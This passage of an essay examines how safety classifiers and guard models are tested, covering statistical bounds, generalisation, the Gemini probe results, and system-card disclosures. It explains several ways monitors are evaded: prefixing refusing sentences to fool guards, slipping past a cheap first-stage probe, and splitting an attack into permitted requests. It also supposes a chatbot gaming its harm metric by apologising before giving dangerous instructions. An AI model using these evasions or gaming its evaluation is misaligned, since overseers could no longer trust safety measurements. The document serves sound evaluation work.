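| Accurate on data like the test set | Errors on a random sample that the developer kept out of training | Cues that run through the whole source |
| Accurate on new sources | Errors on whole datasets left out of training | Sources unlike any of those tested |
| Resistant to people who adapt | Attacks by people or programs that see the verdicts and try again | Attackers with more time, skill or information |

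Accuracy on familiar data doesn't imply accuracy on new sources, because a cue that holds in the familiar data can fail in the new sources, as Fomin showed with left-out datasets. Ranking classifiers by their performance on familiar data can even give the wrong order. Cunningham and colleagues built some classifiers by retraining only the last layers of a large language model. These had about the same loss as much smaller models on data like the training set, but did far better on unseen jailbreaks.

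A classifier that is accurate on new sources may still be vulnerable to attack, because an attacker can search for prompts on which that particular classifier fails. About 2,500 of Cunningham and colleagues' harmful test prompts came from people who were attacking other classifiers and had no access to the ones being tested. The team therefore called for tests with adaptive attackers before any real use.

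They also describe how a system can do well on a fixed test and still be easy to attack. In a two-stage system, a probe that takes little compute screens every prompt and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. On the fixed test, the two-stage system sometimes did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, because the two classifiers made different mistakes and the probe screened out some false alarms. But if an attacker finds a prompt that the probe confidently classifies as safe, that prompt never reaches the strong classifier.

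Resistance to attack, for its part, doesn't imply accuracy. A classifier that blocks everything is impossible to get past and useless.

### What a test with no failures shows

After Feng and colleagues repaired Qwen3Guard-8B, inserting a refusing sentence at the start caused no failures in 282 harmful responses. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p and the examples are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

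(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 282 examples and no failures, the bound is 3/282, about 1.1%. A single failure, as with the repaired LlamaGuard3 models, raises the bound to 1.7%.

The bound applies only to responses like those in WildGuardTest, with those three sentences in that position. It also doesn't limit how much harm the guard misses overall, because only responses that the guard caught before the insertion could count as failures. The unrepaired guard caught only about 229 of the 282. If the repaired guard caught the same number, the bound on the failure rate among caught responses is 3/229, or 1.3%.

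Conflict groups are usually much smaller. With no failures in a group of 30, the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%. A classifier that fails on 5% of such examples would still have a 21% chance of making no errors in that test.

Rewording the same 30 prompts ten times doesn't produce 300 independent examples. Kramár and colleagues list 17,108 jailbreak prompts in their test data, but they made these by applying a set of known jailbreaks to a much smaller set of attacks. If the classifier fails on one jailbreak, it may fail on hundreds of prompts at once, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with 17,108 independent prompts.

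The sample size for a claim about new sources is the number of sources tested. Suppose a classifier performed acceptably on all 17 left-out datasets, and these were drawn at random from all the sources it might be used on. The 95% upper bound on the share of sources where it performs badly would be 16%, even if each dataset contained a million prompts. Developers choose datasets because they are available, not at random, so even this figure is probably too optimistic.

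### Testing many candidate cues

A developer who tests 20 cues at the 5% significance level has a good chance of a false finding. If the classifier uses none of them and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each cue has to pass at 0.25%. This makes real cues harder to detect, especially in small groups. A developer can instead treat the first round as a search, then use new examples to retest the cues it finds.

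The same problem affects clean results. If all 20 cues produce no failures, a developer may want to claim that every one of the 20 failure rates is below some bound. For 95% confidence in the whole set, each separate bound has to be wider:

| Examples per cue, no failures | Upper bound for one cue | Upper bound for all 20 cues together |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 282 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
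| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Worst-group accuracy also tends to fall by chance as the number of groups grows. If a classifier is right 90% of the time in each of 20 groups, and the test has 30 examples per group, there is a 78% chance that at least one group will score 80% or less. A report that gives only the worst group's score, without the number of groups and their sizes, can make a classifier that is equally accurate in every group look less accurate in some.

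### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues' study is unusually informative because it reports error rates for each kind of data at a threshold fixed in advance. The probes run on Gemini 2.5 Flash and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose each threshold on validation data and applied it to nine test sets, all of which differed from the training and validation data. For instance, the harmless training prompts came from one Google product and the harmless test prompts from another. The validation set had no harmless coding prompts, while the short harmless test prompts were all about coding.

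The training data included no very long prompts. The harmless long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code. An ordinary attention probe learns how much weight to give each token and takes a weighted average over the whole prompt. The team selected a probe that takes such an average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest, so that harmless text elsewhere can't dilute a short harmful request.

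The table shows some of the results. The last two rows are language models that received the prompt with instructions to classify it.

| Classifier | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks hidden in stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
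| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Selected design, highest window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |

The attention probe has a weighted error of only 3.53% even though it misses 88% of the long attacks. The weighting gives ordinary harmless prompts far more influence than attacks. This makes sense for a service where attacks are rare, but it means that a classifier can have a low weighted error and still fail in a way that an attacker could easily exploit. The ranking also depends on the weights. Kramár and colleagues describe a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms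 on harmless security questions, but the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With the stated weight of 5, the attention probe's error would be about 7.3% and Flash Lite's about 6.7%, which would reverse their order.

Overfitting in the usual sense doesn't explain the missed long attacks. The team trained the probes with weight decay, a form of weight penalty, and saw little or no overfitting on the validation sets. Either changing the design or adding long prompts to the training data reduced the misses to a few per cent. Adding the prompts made training 22 times more expensive, so the team preferred the new design.

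The new design did not help much with attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and the selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and training on diverse data. The results on long prompts support both parts of this conclusion, although either remedy was enough by itself for those prompts. The evidence that more varied training would fix the failures on story and multi-turn attacks is weaker, because the team did not vary the amount of either kind of data.

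The paper calls the story set "adaptive red teaming", but Gemini rewrote each attack in a single step for the final version. The set therefore tests generalisation to a new style more than resistance to an attacker who responds to a probe's verdicts.

Some of the samples were also small. The paper lists 1,718 long attacks for testing, but the error rates fit a sample of 231. For example, the selected probe's 3.03% is 7/231. A note on data leakage may explain the difference, since it describes removing 1,711 long prompts whose underlying request matched one in the training data. One variant missed none of the long attacks but flagged 6.5% of harmless long prompts. If the sample was 231, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1.3%.

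The rates for harmless multi-turn conversations about security are consistent with a sample of 61 conversations. The selected probe flagged 11.5% of them, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 22%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge wide error bars and found no significant difference between their best designs, even after training each from 100 random starting points. The results are good evidence that the plain attention probe fails on long prompts, but not that any one of the new designs is better than another.

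### When a classifier judges another system

When researchers use a safety classifier to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, the classifier's errors become part of the chatbot's safety score. If the chatbot answers harmfully at rate h, and the judge has a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f, the measured rate is

m = t·h + f·(1 − h)

Suppose two chatbots each give harmful answers to 10% of requests, and WildGuard-7B is used to detect those answers. It caught 67.4% of harmful responses in Feng and colleagues' test, so, ignoring false alarms, the first chatbot's measured rate would be 6.7%. If the second chatbot opens each harmful answer with whichever of the three refusing sentences misleads WildGuard-7B, the detection rate drops to 29.7% and the measured rate to 3.0%. The second chatbot would then appear less than half as harmful as the first, even though the two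 are equally harmful. A company that trained its chatbot to lower the measured rate could end up teaching it to apologise before giving dangerous instructions.

Solving the equation for h gives a correction:

h = (m − f) / (t − f)

This works only if t and f are right for each chatbot. In the example, using t = 0.674 for both chatbots would leave the false difference in place. People therefore have to label a sample of each chatbot's answers, including answers that the judge passed.

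False alarms cause the opposite error when researchers test jailbreaks. Researchers commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many sampled answers. If the judge has a false-positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, 63% of requests would count as successful after 100 samples each, even if every answer were harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a comparison in which the best-of-N attack, which samples many variations of a prompt, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest once each rate was multiplied by the judge's precision. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. Multiplying by precision corrects only for false alarms, so an attack would still look too weak if the judge tends to miss its harmful answers.

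### What system cards disclose

System cards describe the tests that AI companies ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage safeguard against cyberattacks. A probe screens all traffic, and a trained language model examines what the probe flags. The card reports that the safeguard scored at or near the maximum on a test of harmful requests, but the text doesn't give the number of examples. Even a perfect score on 300 examples would be compatible with a true miss rate of 1%.

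The card measures false alarms on real traffic, which is more informative than invented prompts. A language model decided which sessions with earlier Claude models were purely defensive, and the new safeguard blocked significantly fewer of them than the safeguard for Claude Fable 5 did. For a separate test of requests to find software vulnerabilities, Anthropic used its monitoring probes to sample traffic and had a language model grade it. This sample probably lacks requests that those probes missed. If the deployed probe misses similar requests, the test will underestimate how often it fails to detect them.

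A classifier that blocks less often isn't necessarily better. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers triggered on 5% of the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42%. Users will see fewer interruptions, but the figures don't separate harmless tasks from those the classifiers should have blocked.

In Anthropic's automated test, a language model without safety training attacks the protected model. It gets 400 calls, is notified when it is blocked, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. A program checks whether it achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. Both the feedback and the number of attempts help the attacker. Even without feedback, an attacker who succeeds on 0.1% of independent tries has a 33% chance of at least one success in 400. If the success rate is 1% per try, that chance rises to 98%.

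Anthropic also hired outside testers, including Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without obtaining a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions its testers split an attack into requests that were individually permitted, and in four of those sessions they obtained an exploit with help from a weaker model. The classifier may have judged every one of those requests correctly under Anthropic's policy, in which case measuring its accuracy on single conversations would not have revealed the problem. The card appropriately describes bypassing the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

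OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports refusal rates on fixed jailbreaks with 95% confidence intervals. Half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. In a second test, attackers adapt over several turns, and the model succeeds only if it resists every attempt. Both tests are good practice, but OpenAI ran them without its production classifiers, so they measure the model's own refusals.

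Miss rates measured separately for a model and its classifier can't simply be multiplied to estimate the safety of the whole system. If each misses 5% of attacks, 0.25% get past both when their errors are independent, but 5% do when they miss the same attacks. OpenAI trained the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make their errors less alike, but only a test of the full system can measure how well this worked. OpenAI's public account of the safeguards leaves out details that might help attackers, which is sensible but limits what outsiders can verify.

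### What a report should contain

To let a reader judge a claim about a safety classifier, a report should give:

- the version of the classifier, the threshold in use and the definition of harm;
- the origin of the training, validation and test data, and how the developer removed overlap between them;
- the number of examples and both error rates for every group, with confidence intervals;
- separate results for each source left out of training, including harmless ones;
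- every cue tested, including those with no effect, and any correction for the number of tests;
- who or what labelled the test examples, and how often people disagreed with an automated judge;
- what attackers knew, what feedback they received, how many attempts they made and which safeguards were switched on.
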